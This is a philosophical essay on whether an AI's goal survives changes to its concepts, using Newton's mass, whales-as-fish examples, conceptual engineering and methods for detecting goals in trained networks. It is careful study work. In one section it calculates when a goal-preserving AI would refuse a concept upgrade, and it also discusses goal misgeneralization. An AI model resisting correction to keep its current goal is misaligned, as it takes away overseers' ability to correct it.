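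Suppose an eighteenth-century hospital had an AI whose goal was to keep a supply of dephlogisticated air. If the programmers taught it the concept by showing it jars of the gas, it should store oxygen. If they gave it only the chemists' definition, no gas would meet its goal. If they did both, one part of the program might recognise the gas by its effect on a candle while another checked whether phlogiston had been removed. After the AI learned modern chemistry, the first part would still count the jars of oxygen towards the goal, but the second would reject them all. An engineer could trace each part's use of the concept back to what fixed its reference, but would still have to decide which part expressed the goal.

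### Newton's mass

In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that in some cases no such history would settle what a term referred to. His example was "mass" as Isaac Newton used it. Newton's physics combines two principles: a body has the same mass for every observer, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. Einstein's special relativity contains two quantities that resemble Newton's mass. *Proper mass* is the mass that a body has when measured at rest. *Relativistic mass* increases with speed:

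relativistic mass = proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. Proper mass is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the momentum of a moving body. Relativistic mass times velocity does give the momentum, but relativistic mass differs between observers. Each quantity satisfies one of Newton's principles and violates the other.

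Field concluded that there was no fact about whether Newton's word "mass" referred to proper mass or relativistic mass, and said that it *partially denoted* both. A Newtonian sentence is then true if it is true on both interpretations, false if it is false on both, and neither if the two differ. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true. "A body has the same mass for every observer" is neither true nor false, because it is true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass.

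John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton's word referred to proper mass. Physicists today usually mean proper mass when they say "mass". But that convention may reflect a choice they made after learning about relativity, much as our confidence that a plane isn't a bird reflects our already having a word for planes.

Field's example also supports Yudkowsky against Tegmark. A physicist in 1800 would have considered mass as well defined as any quantity in science. If Field is right, a goal stated in terms of mass would have had two interpretations that nobody at the time could have told apart. Stating a goal in physical quantities therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay well defined.

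### Minimising the mass of a payload

Suppose engineers who know only Newton's physics build an AI to design spacecraft and give it the goal of minimising the mass of the payload. The AI then discovers relativity, which distinguishes relativistic mass from proper mass. At the speeds of ordinary rockets, it will rank almost any pair of designs the same way whichever of the two it minimises. A 100-kilogram payload travelling at 11 kilometres per second has a relativistic mass only about 0.07 milligrams greater than its proper mass.

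They can disagree about much faster craft. Suppose the AI is choosing among three designs for an interstellar probe, with each probe's speed measured from Earth:

| Design | Cruising speed | Proper mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6c | 100 kg | 125 kg |
| B | 0.1c | 110 kg | 110.6 kg |
| C | 0.6c | 105 kg | 131.3 kg |

The AI should choose A if its goal was about proper mass, and B if it was about relativistic mass. It can reject C on either interpretation, because A has less mass than C on both measures. Under Field's rule for sentences, "A has less mass than C" is true, while "A has less mass than B" is neither true nor false.

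A cautious AI could act only on comparisons that hold under both interpretations, but then it couldn't choose between A and B. It could instead take a weighted average of the two masses. With equal weights, the average is 112.5 for A and about 110.3 for B, so the AI would choose B, which has the lower average. If the weight on proper mass rises above about 0.59, it would choose A. The AI can't get this weight from the engineers' old usage, because their physics had only one kind of mass.

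The relativistic interpretation also requires choosing an observer. An observer travelling alongside a probe would measure its relativistic mass as equal to its proper mass, and would then prefer A. Newtonian engineers had no reason to specify an observer, since in their physics every observer would measure the same mass. If the AI measures from Earth, it can reduce a payload's relativistic mass by flying it more slowly, which may defeat the purpose of the mission.

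As with the isotopes and the planets, the engineers' purpose could settle the matter if they cared about mass only as a means to something else. If they wanted to limit the load on the crane that lifts the probe onto the launch pad, they should choose A, because a probe at rest has only its proper mass. If they wanted to limit the energy needed to bring the probe up to cruising speed, they should choose B, because A would need about 45 times as much.

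## Whether a goal survives an upgrade that changes what it picks out

Engineers are often confident that they are improving an AI's concept, but the improvement can still reverse the AI's choices. Suppose an AI has the goal of protecting fish, and it counts whales as fish. It has to choose between plan A, which would save 100 fish and no whales, and plan B, which would save 40 fish and 80 whales. Before it chooses, its engineers install a corrected concept of fish that excludes whales. The AI would have chosen plan B, which saves 120 animals it used to count as fish, but it now chooses plan A because plan B saves only 40.

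| Plan | Count under the old concept | Count under the corrected concept |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100 fish | 100 | 100 |
| B: 40 fish and 80 whales | 120 | 40 |

The AI would have chosen plan B before the upgrade, and it chooses plan A afterwards. Did the upgrade change its goal, or only help it pursue the goal it already had?

### The argument that the goal changed

The argument for a changed goal has two premises and a conclusion:

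1. A goal is a ranking of outcomes.
2. The AI used to rank the outcome of plan B above the outcome of plan A, and now it ranks them the other way round.
3. So the AI's goal has changed.

One could reply that the AI always wanted to save as many fish as possible, and only its belief about which plan would do so has changed. Similarly, a shopper who wants the heavier of two melons may put one back and take the other when she learns that the scales are faulty, but she still wants the heavier one.

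The two sides disagree about which part of the AI's reasoning is its goal. Let c(o) be the number of fish in outcome o according to the AI's concept c, and let u be the rule that more fish are better. The AI ranks outcomes by u(c(o)). On the first view, the goal is the whole combination of u and c, so changing c changes the goal. On the second view, the goal is to have more of whatever c is supposed to measure, so making c more accurate leaves the goal unchanged.

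The argument works only if "outcome" means the same thing in both premises. The first premise is plausible for complete descriptions of outcomes, which would include the fact that the 80 whales have lungs, suckle their young and descend from land animals. If an AI ranks complete descriptions, no further belief about what they contain can change its ranking. But the old AI may have known almost nothing about whales. In that case, it was ranking incomplete descriptions when it preferred plan B, and filling in a gap can be enough to change such a ranking.

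### A full-information test

One way to decide between the two views is to ask whether the old system would still count whales as fish if it knew every fact about them. If it would not, its preference for plan B depended on ignorance. The upgrade was then *faithful*, meaning that the upgrade made the concept more accurate by the standard that already fixed what the concept was about. If the old system would still count whales as fish, it had no mistaken belief to correct, and the old and new goals are different.

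The test is a new proposal, but it has precedents. Chalmers's primary intensions depend on how a rational thinker would classify a scenario after considering it. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a definition of "good" that also appeals to an idealised agent. On his definition, what is good for a person depends on what a nearly omniscient and instrumentally rational version of her would want her actual self to want (as summarised in McPherson and Plunkett 2021, *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*).

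The closest precedent is Totschnig's (2020) discussion, in *Fully Autonomous AI*, of goals stated in obsolete terms such as "phlogiston". Totschnig asks whether we should interpret such a goal as the people who wrote it understood it, or as they would have if they had known what we know today. Totschnig compares this to the long debate over how to interpret political constitutions, and leaves the question open.

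His question is about the people who wrote the goal and the test is about the AI that has it, so the answers can differ. Suppose the designers would stop including whales in the goal if they knew all the facts, but the AI wouldn't. The upgrade then changes the AI's goal, and the designers may welcome this because the AI had the wrong goal from the beginning.

The result of the test depends on what fixed the AI's concept. Here are three AIs that all counted whales as fish before the upgrade:

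| What fixed the concept of fish | Would whales count, given all the facts? | Preferred plan | Was the upgrade faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to biologists | No | A | Yes |
| The description "finned animal that lives in the sea" | Yes | B | No |
| Photographs of cod and sharks, plus anything of the same kind | It depends on what "the same kind" means | A or B | Unclear |

Engineers would have to word the facts neutrally. They could tell the AI that whales breathe air and let it draw its own conclusion, but telling it that whales aren't fish would give it the answer. For the AI that defers to biologists, the relevant facts include how biologists classify whales. Engineers should also avoid supplying the facts by retraining the AI, because retraining might alter the concept they are trying to test.

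Full information might also give the AI a new reason to care about whales. If it learned that whales are intelligent and sociable, it might choose plan B while agreeing that they aren't fish. So the engineers need to find out how the AI classifies whales as well as which plan it prefers.

### Did anyone discover that whales aren't fish?

The third AI gives a reason to doubt that the new concept is a correction. Whales aren't fish if animals are of the same kind when they breathe through gills, but they are fish if animals are of the same kind when they belong to the same branch of the family tree. A cod is more closely related to a whale than to a shark, so any complete branch that contains both cod and sharks also contains whales. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* quotes Soares, an AI researcher, who said in 2021 that if we define "fish" by ancestry, then mammals are fish just as whales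 are mammals. An AI with this concept would choose plan B, and it would also have to protect humans, because they are mammals too.

On the view of reference that Putnam applied to water, "fish" referred to one natural kind all along, and scientists discovered that whales don't belong to it. People who called whales fish were therefore wrong, and so was the AI. LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, agrees that samples help to fix reference, but he denies that scientists discovered that whales aren't fish. He argues that research often reveals several kinds a term could refer to, and that scientists then refine the term in light of facts that those who introduced it couldn't have anticipated. In his view, scientists made it true by stipulation that whales are mammals and not fish.

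A review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* contrasts the word "fish" with "jade", which turned out to refer to two minerals. Experts persuaded the public to stop calling whales fish, but nobody encouraged people to change how they used "jade". In *Are Whales Fish?*, Dupré also attributes the distinction between whales and fish more to changes in culture and language than to scientific discovery.

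There may be no single correct theory of how kind terms refer. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) reports experiments on how people use these terms and argues that no leading theory fits all of them. Each theory seems right about some terms, and a term's reference may sometimes be indeterminate. So anyone who claims that an upgrade is faithful to a goal needs evidence about the particular concept, not just a general theory of reference.

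If LaPorte is right, there is sometimes no fact about whether an upgrade preserved a goal, much as Field thought there was no fact about which kind of mass Newton meant. The third AI might exclude whales if it read about gills first and include them if it read about ancestry first. It definitely preferred plan B before the upgrade, but there may be no fact about whether that preference was a mistake. Installing the new concept would then be a decision and not a correction, like assigning values to the two isotopes of carbon.

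### Totschnig's argument

Totschnig argues that a general AI, meaning one that develops an understanding of the whole world including itself, may well change its final goal as it learns. Omohundro, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others argue that a rational agent will never change its final goal. Totschnig calls this the *finality argument* and thinks it wrongly assumes that an agent's goal is entirely separate from its understanding of the world.

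Totschnig's first objection is that an agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so its understanding of the goal will probably change when the picture does. Petersen had suggested that a precise technical specification, such as the exact alloy and dimensions of a paperclip, might avoid this. Totschnig replies that technical terms also depend on theories. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If the physics behind these terms turned out to be wrong, an AI with a goal stated in metres would have to reinterpret the goal or abandon it as meaningless.

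Defenders of the finality argument could say that the goal at least keeps its wording. Totschnig thinks this would give designers little control, since nobody can predict how a superhuman AI will come to understand the words. He concludes that an AI that reinterprets its goal is, in practice, setting its own goal.

Someone who identifies goals by what they refer to can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. The AI that defers to biologists understands "fish" differently after the upgrade, but it is still trying to protect the same animals. This reply is stronger than the one about wording, because two goals can have the same wording but refer to different things.

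But the reply works only if something had already fixed what the goal referred to. It fails for the AI that relied on the description "finned animal that lives in the sea", because the upgrade gave that AI a different goal. For the AI trained on photographs, nothing may have settled whether the goal covered whales. If that AI settled it alone, it would be doing roughly what Totschnig describes. He is also right about control, because designers who were counting on the 80 whales being safe will be surprised by plan A even if the goal never changed.

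Totschnig's second objection is that a general AI would adopt only goals it considered valid, because it would understand that a goal has no force unless it serves some value. He expects it to change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. The fish AI, for example, might conclude that the point of protecting fish is to keep the seas healthy, and start protecting whales for the same reason.

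He considers this objection indisputable, but it seems weaker than the first. Petersen's version of Hume's dilemma applies to it, because if the AI judges fish protection by whether it keeps the seas healthy, then healthy seas were already its real final goal. An AI could also understand that people expect goals to have a justification without wanting a justification for its own goals.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a commentary on Totschnig's article, describes a system with a hierarchy of utility functions. The top function might be to serve humanity, and it would select lower ones, such as making paperclips until there were enough. Totschnig would presumably object that the top function still couldn't change. Dennis isn't convinced that this would prevent the system from being fully autonomous, since the system could adopt and drop many goals as circumstances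 required. She adds that an AI might be both autonomous and friendly if people could impose values on it instead of leaving it to find its own. They would still have to specify those values accurately.

Totschnig also complains that his opponents imagine future AI as similar to today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), a philosopher responding on a research-ethics blog, suspects that the whole discussion follows a norm of projecting the right human self-image onto future AI, and questions whether that is a meaningful aim. The fish case doesn't require us to settle how to picture future AI, because it assumes only a system that classifies animals and chooses between plans.

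### Would the AI accept the upgrade?

Omohundro's goal-preserving agents judge a change to themselves by its expected results. The fish AI will carry out plan A if it accepts the upgrade and plan B if it refuses. Accepting lowers the number of fish from 120 to 100 under its old concept, but raises the number of real fish, meaning fish under the corrected concept, from 40 to 100.

Everitt and colleagues' condition doesn't settle which calculation the AI should use, because "current utility function" could mean the AI's present method of counting or the quantity that method is supposed to count.

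Suppose the AI treats its concept as a fallible guide to what fish are, and gives a probability of q to whales not being fish. The expected number of fish saved is then:

accept the upgrade: 100

refuse the upgrade: 120(1 − q) + 40q = 120 − 80q

The AI should accept if q is above 0.25. If q is 0.5, for example, refusing would save only 80 fish on average. But an AI whose goal is to maximise whatever its present classifier counts has no such uncertainty. No fact about whales could show that the AI was wrong to count them, so it will refuse.

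The AI may also have a third option. It could accept the new concept and rewrite its goal as "protect fish and whales".

| Response | Plan chosen | Count under the old concept | Count under the corrected concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the upgrade | B | 120 | 40 |
| Accept the upgrade | A | 100 | 100 |
| Accept it and rewrite the goal | B | 120 | 40 |

Rewriting the goal is the kind of transposition that Bostrom's footnote describes. It lets the AI use better biology, perhaps to predict where whales will go, without changing how it ranks the two plans. An AI that cares about the old category should therefore not object to the new concept, as long as it can adjust its goal. Engineers could offer an AI all three responses. If it chose to rewrite its goal, that would be evidence that it wanted to protect the old category. If it accepted the upgrade without rewriting its goal, that would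 be evidence that it wanted to protect fish, whatever they turned out to be.

An AI that is willing to accept corrections can be misled. Someone who wanted to hunt whales could offer it a concept of fish that excluded whales and claim that this was a scientific advance. If q were 0.3, the AI would think whales were probably fish, but it would still accept the upgrade and abandon 80 of them, because 100 is more than 96. If it had time, it would have good reason to investigate further before choosing.

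An AI might also change its goal by accident. Dennis rejects the claim that a rational agent will never take an action that changes its utility function, because an agent can't foresee everything its actions will do. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world itself. The fish AI might install a faster image-recognition program without realising that the program ignores whales. Dennis adds that, instead of simply maximising expected utility, real systems may settle for a good enough action when time is short, or prefer a safer action to one with a higher expected score. The goal-preservation argument therefore supports a prediction about what an AI would try to do, but doesn't guarantee that its goal will stay the same.

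### The charge of changing the subject

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about human concepts. Rudolf Carnap recommended *explication*, which replaces an everyday concept with a more precise and useful one. He used fish as an example in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Zoologists replaced the everyday concept of an animal that lives in water with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *Piscis*, that excludes whales. He thought that factual discoveries had prompted zoologists to change the rules of language, but that they weren't correcting a factual error. LaPorte's view is similar.

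P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. If people ask a philosophical question using an everyday concept, an answer that uses a different concept doesn't address their question. He compared giving such an answer to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. One could similarly object that the engineers behind the fish upgrade gave the AI something else to protect, rather than making it better at protecting what it used to protect.

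Philosophers call the deliberate improvement of concepts *conceptual engineering*, and many have answered Strawson by arguing that a *topic* can survive a change of concept. Cappelen holds in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control* that people can keep discussing the same topic even when the extension and intension of their word have changed. For example, people who used "family" before and after its meaning shifted can still disagree about what families are. Cappelen doesn't think any single feature has to persist. A topic continues because its stages are causally connected, and whether it has continued also depends on what the people in a conversation accept and on the interests of whoever interprets them.

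This helps to explain why people would naturally say that the upgraded AI still protects fish, but it's too permissive as a standard for goals. Suppose saboteurs altered the AI's concept a little at a time until it protected submarines. Each stage would be causally connected to the one before, so by this standard the AI would still have its original goal. Cappelen could answer that no sensible interpreter would treat fish and submarines as one topic, but then the verdict depends on the interpreter's standard, which is what we were trying to find.

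Tim Sundell argues against Cappelen that something more must explain why the topic is the same. If two speakers use "family" for different things, one can truly say that families have a certain feature while the other truly denies it, so they may not really disagree. Sundell, Sally Haslanger, Amie Thomasson and others suggest that a topic can continue because the concept keeps its function. Cappelen replies that conceptual engineers may want to change a concept's function too.

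Appealing to function is harder with an AI, because the function of "fish" in its decisions is to mark what it should protect, and a concept of submarines installed in the same place would have the same function. The appeal helps only if we describe the function more fully, for instance as marking the animals that a fishing quota is meant to conserve. The corrected concept may then serve that function better than the old one did.

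*What Topic Continuity Problem?* (2022) argues that a topic can survive even when one concept replaces another. Whether it does depends on what the topic is and on whether we are replacing a conceptual tool or a conceptual role. For the fish AI, a better way of recognising fish would be a new tool, while a change in what the AI does with the animals it recognises would be a new role. This distinction helps, but it doesn't settle whether the old way of recognising fish was a tool for finding something else or itself defined the goal.

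McPherson and Plunkett ask what it would be useful to mean by "topic continuity". They identify several kinds that people may care about, which concern whether people can still communicate smoothly, whether a word still represents what mattered to its earlier users, and whether people still draw the same inferences from it. The interests of the people in the conversation determine how much each kind matters and how much continuity is enough.

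They illustrate this with Railton's definition of "good". Suppose that under this definition people could communicate as easily as before, but the word no longer guided their decisions in the same way. People who mainly wanted guidance could then truly say that the topic had changed, while people who mainly wanted to coordinate could truly say that it hadn't.

### Different standards for different purposes

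Phillips's *Cetacean semantics* describes *Maurice v. Judd*, an 1818 case in which an American court had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. New York required merchants to have fish oil inspected, and the inspector James Maurice accused the merchant Samuel Judd of buying three uninspected kegs of whale oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is, but the jury found against Judd.

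The philosopher Mark Sainsbury finds this verdict puzzling. It is hard to see how the jurors could have been wrong about whales, since most people around them used "fish" to include whales and a community's usage determines what its words mean. But if the jurors simply meant something different by "fish", the court had no real disagreement to settle. Martí and Ramírez Ludeña (2020) suggest that it is plausible to call the verdict correct and also plausible to call it incorrect, even though the two responses contradict each other.

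Phillips replies that the court had to decide what the law meant by "fish oil", not whether whales are fish. Legislators had passed the law after fraud in the trade in what we would now call fish liver oil, and merchants never sold whale oil as "fish oil". One merchant said the two oils were as different as molasses and sugar. This favours Judd, but laws apply to the whole community, and most people at the time called whales fish, which favours Maurice. Legislators soon clarified the law to exclude whale oil.

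Phillips cites two nineteenth-century philosophers, William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, who thought that whether whales are fish depends on our purpose. Whewell wrote that we shouldn't call whales fish when discussing their anatomy, but may when discussing the whale fishery, because people catch whales in a similar way to fish. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1893 when it ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for import duties, though it accepted that botanists class them as fruit.

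Perhaps whether two goals are the same also depends on why we ask. Consider the AI that defers to biologists, for which the upgrade was faithful:

| Purpose | What to compare | Did the goal change? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour from past choices | The choices the AI makes in situations that are likely to arise | Yes, where whales are involved |
| Certifying safety | Every choice that could do serious harm | Treat it as changed, and test again |
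| Assigning responsibility | What the goal referred to when the designers set it | No |

An observer who watched the old AI choose plans that saved whales would predict the new AI's behaviour badly by assuming its goal was the same. Knowing that the AI deferred to biologists would help, but observers often have only a record of past choices. An inspector who approved the AI when it protected whales has a stronger reason to treat the goal as changed, because her evidence no longer applies to choices that affect whales, even if the upgrade corrected a mistake.

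Responsibility, by contrast, depends on whether the goal survived. If the upgrade was faithful, the AI kept doing what its designers had told it to do, and they may be partly to blame for the whales' deaths because they wrote "fish" without considering whales. If the AI had used the description "finned animal that lives in the sea", the upgrade would have replaced its goal, and more of the blame would fall on the engineers who installed the upgrade.

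A company could abuse this flexibility, for example, by insisting that only reference matters and that its AI therefore has the same goal, just to avoid the cost of new tests. McPherson and Plunkett consider a similar worry about a person who insists on preserving the racist inferences that people draw from a word. They accept that this person's interests could affect whether a change counts as preserving the topic, but point out that preserving the topic is only one consideration among several. A safety rule could avoid the problem by requiring new tests whenever an upgrade reverses a choice with serious consequences, whether or not the goal counts as the same.

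Choosing how to individuate goals according to one's purpose doesn't help the AI decide whether to accept the upgrade. Its purpose is to achieve its goal, and it can't use that purpose to choose between two accounts of what the goal is.

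## What can be tested in trained AI systems

The three fish AIs differed in what had fixed their concept of fish: deference to biologists, a description, or photographs. Engineers can't look up what fixed a trained neural network's concepts, even though they know which examples they trained it on and can record every number inside it. Before asking whether an upgrade changed the network's goal, they need reason to think that it has a goal and that the goal is about fish.

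### Looking for goals inside a network

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats a goal as a *propositional attitude*, which combines an attitude, such as belief or desire, with a proposition, such as "the fish survive". Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network doesn't show which proposition it represents, since it could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because an AI that believes a war has begun is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

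Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, in which a program would use facts about an AI system's computations to list the system's attitudes over time. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. With such a log, engineers could compare the fish AI's goals before and after its upgrade. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades to develop.

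He groups the leading accounts of what makes an internal state be about something, such as fish, under two principles. Under the *information* principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with in the right conditions, such as those of training. Under the *use* principle, it represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour are directed at. For goals, the use principle means roughly that a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. The two principles can assign different meanings to the same state, since a state might respond to both cod and whales but lead the system to send rescue boats only to cod.

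Researchers have already had some success identifying states in networks that resemble beliefs. They use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a fact from a network's internal activity. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained on the board game Othello. Their probe could tell from the network's activity whether a black tile lay on a given square. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a board with a white tile there. It isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals. Training a probe requires known answers, such as the positions of the tiles, and nobody has an independent record of a network's goals.

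A *sparse autoencoder* finds features without labelled examples. It re-expresses a network's activity using many units, only a few of which are active at once. Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied one with 34 million units to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though the researchers used Claude itself to interpret them. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge constantly. But finding a unit for diamonds wouldn't show whether the model had diamonds as a goal or had just processed the word.

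Putnam's Twin Earth raises an objection to the whole project. If the content of a goal depends on a system's surroundings, engineers can't determine it from the computations alone. Chalmers replies that they could add facts about the surroundings, or settle for *narrow content*, which depends only on the system's internal states. For example, they could log "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", which is close to logging a primary intension. Such a log would usually be enough to predict what the AI does in its own environment, but it would be the same for the water AIs on Earth and Twin Earth.

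Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internal methods can identify concepts precisely enough. A probe may seem to find where a network represents truth, but the labels used to train it would fit "widely believed by experts" almost as well. They think that attributing desires requires watching a system across many environments, and that even perfect access to its internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Altering an internal state, as in the Othello experiment, shows that the state affects behaviour. But a network that tracked expert opinion would usually behave like one that tracked truth, so researchers still need cases where expert opinion is wrong.

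### Reading desires from behaviour

Goldstein and Lederman (2025) defend an account of what ChatGPT wants that starts from behaviour. In a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr, Goldstein calls it *objective interpretationism* and compares desires to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. Likewise, a system has a desire if and only if the desire is part of the best theory of its behaviour, whether or not anything inside the system has a matching structure. On this account, a difference in how two AIs represent Venus is a difference in what they want only if it helps explain what they do, as it does when one of them turns down rocket B.

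Goldstein also holds that each conversation with a language model is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, and that it is a mistake to look for a single set of desires for the whole model. If he is right, an engineer who upgrades the fish AI between conversations replaces one agent with another. She then has to ask whether the two agents have the same goal, rather than whether one agent kept its goal.

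A company could also upgrade a model in the middle of a conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that a chat involves no lasting mind, because a conversation with ten exchanges might run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the mind belongs to a character that emerges between the user and the model, so several models can sustain one character. They consider it plausible that the character really has mental states if attributing them is essential for efficient, accurate and robust predictions of the conversation. By that standard, the character could keep its goal after the upgrade, as long as attributing that goal still predicted what the character did.

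Critics object that interpretationism sets too low a bar for having desires. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it attributes mental states to AI systems that don't have them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, observes that under Chalmers's weaker notion of a "quasi-desire", even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user.

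One can test the attribution of a belief or goal by using it to predict new behavior. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that predictability broadly rises with capability. An engineer could similarly infer a goal from one set of a system's choices and test whether it predicts another set. Attributing a desire to know more to ELIZA would do badly on this test, because the attribution predicts that ELIZA will prefer questions whose answers it lacks, and ELIZA has no such preference.

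This helps to show that a system has some goal, but not always which one. "Protect fish" and "protect finned animals that live in the sea" explain an AI's behaviour equally well until the AI has to choose between fish and whales.

### Whether a language model's words refer

Designers often give a language model its goal in words, so it matters whether the words refer to anything when the model uses them. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential from referential meaning. A model might correctly connect "whale" with "mammal" and "mammal" with "breathes air" without any of these words referring to whales.

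Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a language model's words refer. He thinks training extends Kripke's chain of use from the people who wrote the training text to the model, at least for names and "paradigm terms", which are roughly words like "water" whose reference depends on samples. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about a network's internal states. In their example, cats cause people to write about cats, and the text causes the network's cat-related activity, so a causal chain runs from cats to the network.

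The main objection is that reference requires more than a causal chain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if their user has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's use of a name belongs to the causal chain of human uses. He thinks the model's outputs can still be true or false, but traces their reference to the intentions behind its design. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point to cases in which a model coins a new name, which has no earlier use to inherit a reference from.

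These accounts differ on what could change the reference of an AI's words. Suppose a company replaces the model behind the fish AI and keeps the written instruction "protect fish". If Koch is right, "fish" can keep its reference even if the new model classifies whales differently, because both models inherit the word from the same community. If Wheeler is right, the reference could change when a new team with different intentions takes over, even if the model stays the same.

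But Koch's argument is about what words refer to, not what a model intends by them, and he assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states like ours. Even if he is right, a model could write "I will protect the whales" in meaningful English and then choose plans that save only cod. Researchers have to test the model's choices to find out what they are directed at.

### Three tests

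Suppose engineers retrain the fish AI and want evidence about its goal. In a *feature test*, they check whether the internal feature that used to respond to fish is still there. In a *classification test*, they check whether the old and new AIs classify the same cases the same way. In a *choice test*, they offer options that two candidate goals rank differently, such as the plans that save different numbers of fish and whales.

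| Test | Standard of sameness it bears on | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Way of representing | What the feature refers to, or whether the AI wants the thing it represents |
| Classification | Extension, and also intension if the cases include hypothetical ones | Whether the AI pursues what it classifies as fish |
| Choice | Extension of the goal, in the situations tested | Whether a new choice comes from a new goal, a new concept or a new belief |

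Testing what a goal refers to and testing how it is represented can easily give different results. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.9 for cod and 0.6 for whales, and the AI counts an animal as a fish if the strength is above 0.5. If retraining raises the threshold to 0.7, the AI stops counting whales as fish even though the feature is unchanged. A network could also learn an entirely new feature that sorts every animal as the old one did.

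The value of a classification test depends on the cases it includes. If the two AIs agree on 300 randomly chosen photographs, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 1 per cent of photographs of that sort. But if whales appear in one photograph in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a whale. The engineers would do better to choose cases where they expect rival concepts to give different classifications, though they would have to think of those concepts first.

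Choice tests have a different weakness, because small changes in presentation can alter the result. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied language models in games where one player divides money with another. Most models favoured equal splits, and their estimated aversion to inequality was higher than is typical of people. But the models moved towards maximising their own payoff when the researchers hid the social context or added *control vectors*, patterns that push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

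The estimates use a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If a player divides 10 and keeps x, where x is at least 5, the player's utility is

U(x) = x − β(2x − 10)

where β measures dislike of having more than the other player. An equal split always scores 5. Keeping everything scores 10 − 10β, which is 4 if β is 0.6 and 6 if β is 0.4. A modest change in β can therefore switch the best choice from sharing equally to sharing nothing.

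Hiding the social context may produce the same selfish choice as adding a control vector, but for different reasons. With the context hidden, the model might still have the goal of treating people fairly but no longer recognise the other player as a person. A control vector might instead change how much weight the model gives to fairness. Engineers who recorded only the choices couldn't tell these cases apart, so they would also need to test how the model classified the other player.

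Another test is whether a model will work for what it chooses. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment that estimates language models' preferences from their choices between pairs of outcomes, then tests whether the preferred outcomes work as incentives. This requires tasks on which a model can do better by trying harder. Forcefully instructing models to do well made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but it did improve their persuasive essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese, so the experiment used those tasks. The same method could be used on the fish AI. If it chose to save whales in a questionnaire but worked no harder when whales depended on its work, its answers would be weak evidence of a goal.

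### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known choice test on a trained system comes from Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin would have behaved the same as one whose goal was to reach the end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

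In the training levels, the two goals had the same extension but different intensions, like saving creatures with hearts and saving creatures with kidneys. The researchers rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, but pursuing either goal would have earned that reward. When they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the failures became much rarer.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It tended to go to the gem, although its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered more. The case resembles that of the islanders who had to decide whether an aeroplane was a bird, except that the researchers could observe the agent's choice without having any reason to call it correct or mistaken.

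The CoinRun agent may have had the goal of reaching the end of the level, or it may only have had a habit of moving right. It may also have had the goal of getting coins but failed to recognise one that wasn't next to the end wall, in which case the fault was in its concept of a coin and not in its goal. Researchers could test for the habit by putting the end of the level on the left, and could test the concept by probing whether the agent's internal activity represents coins in unusual places.

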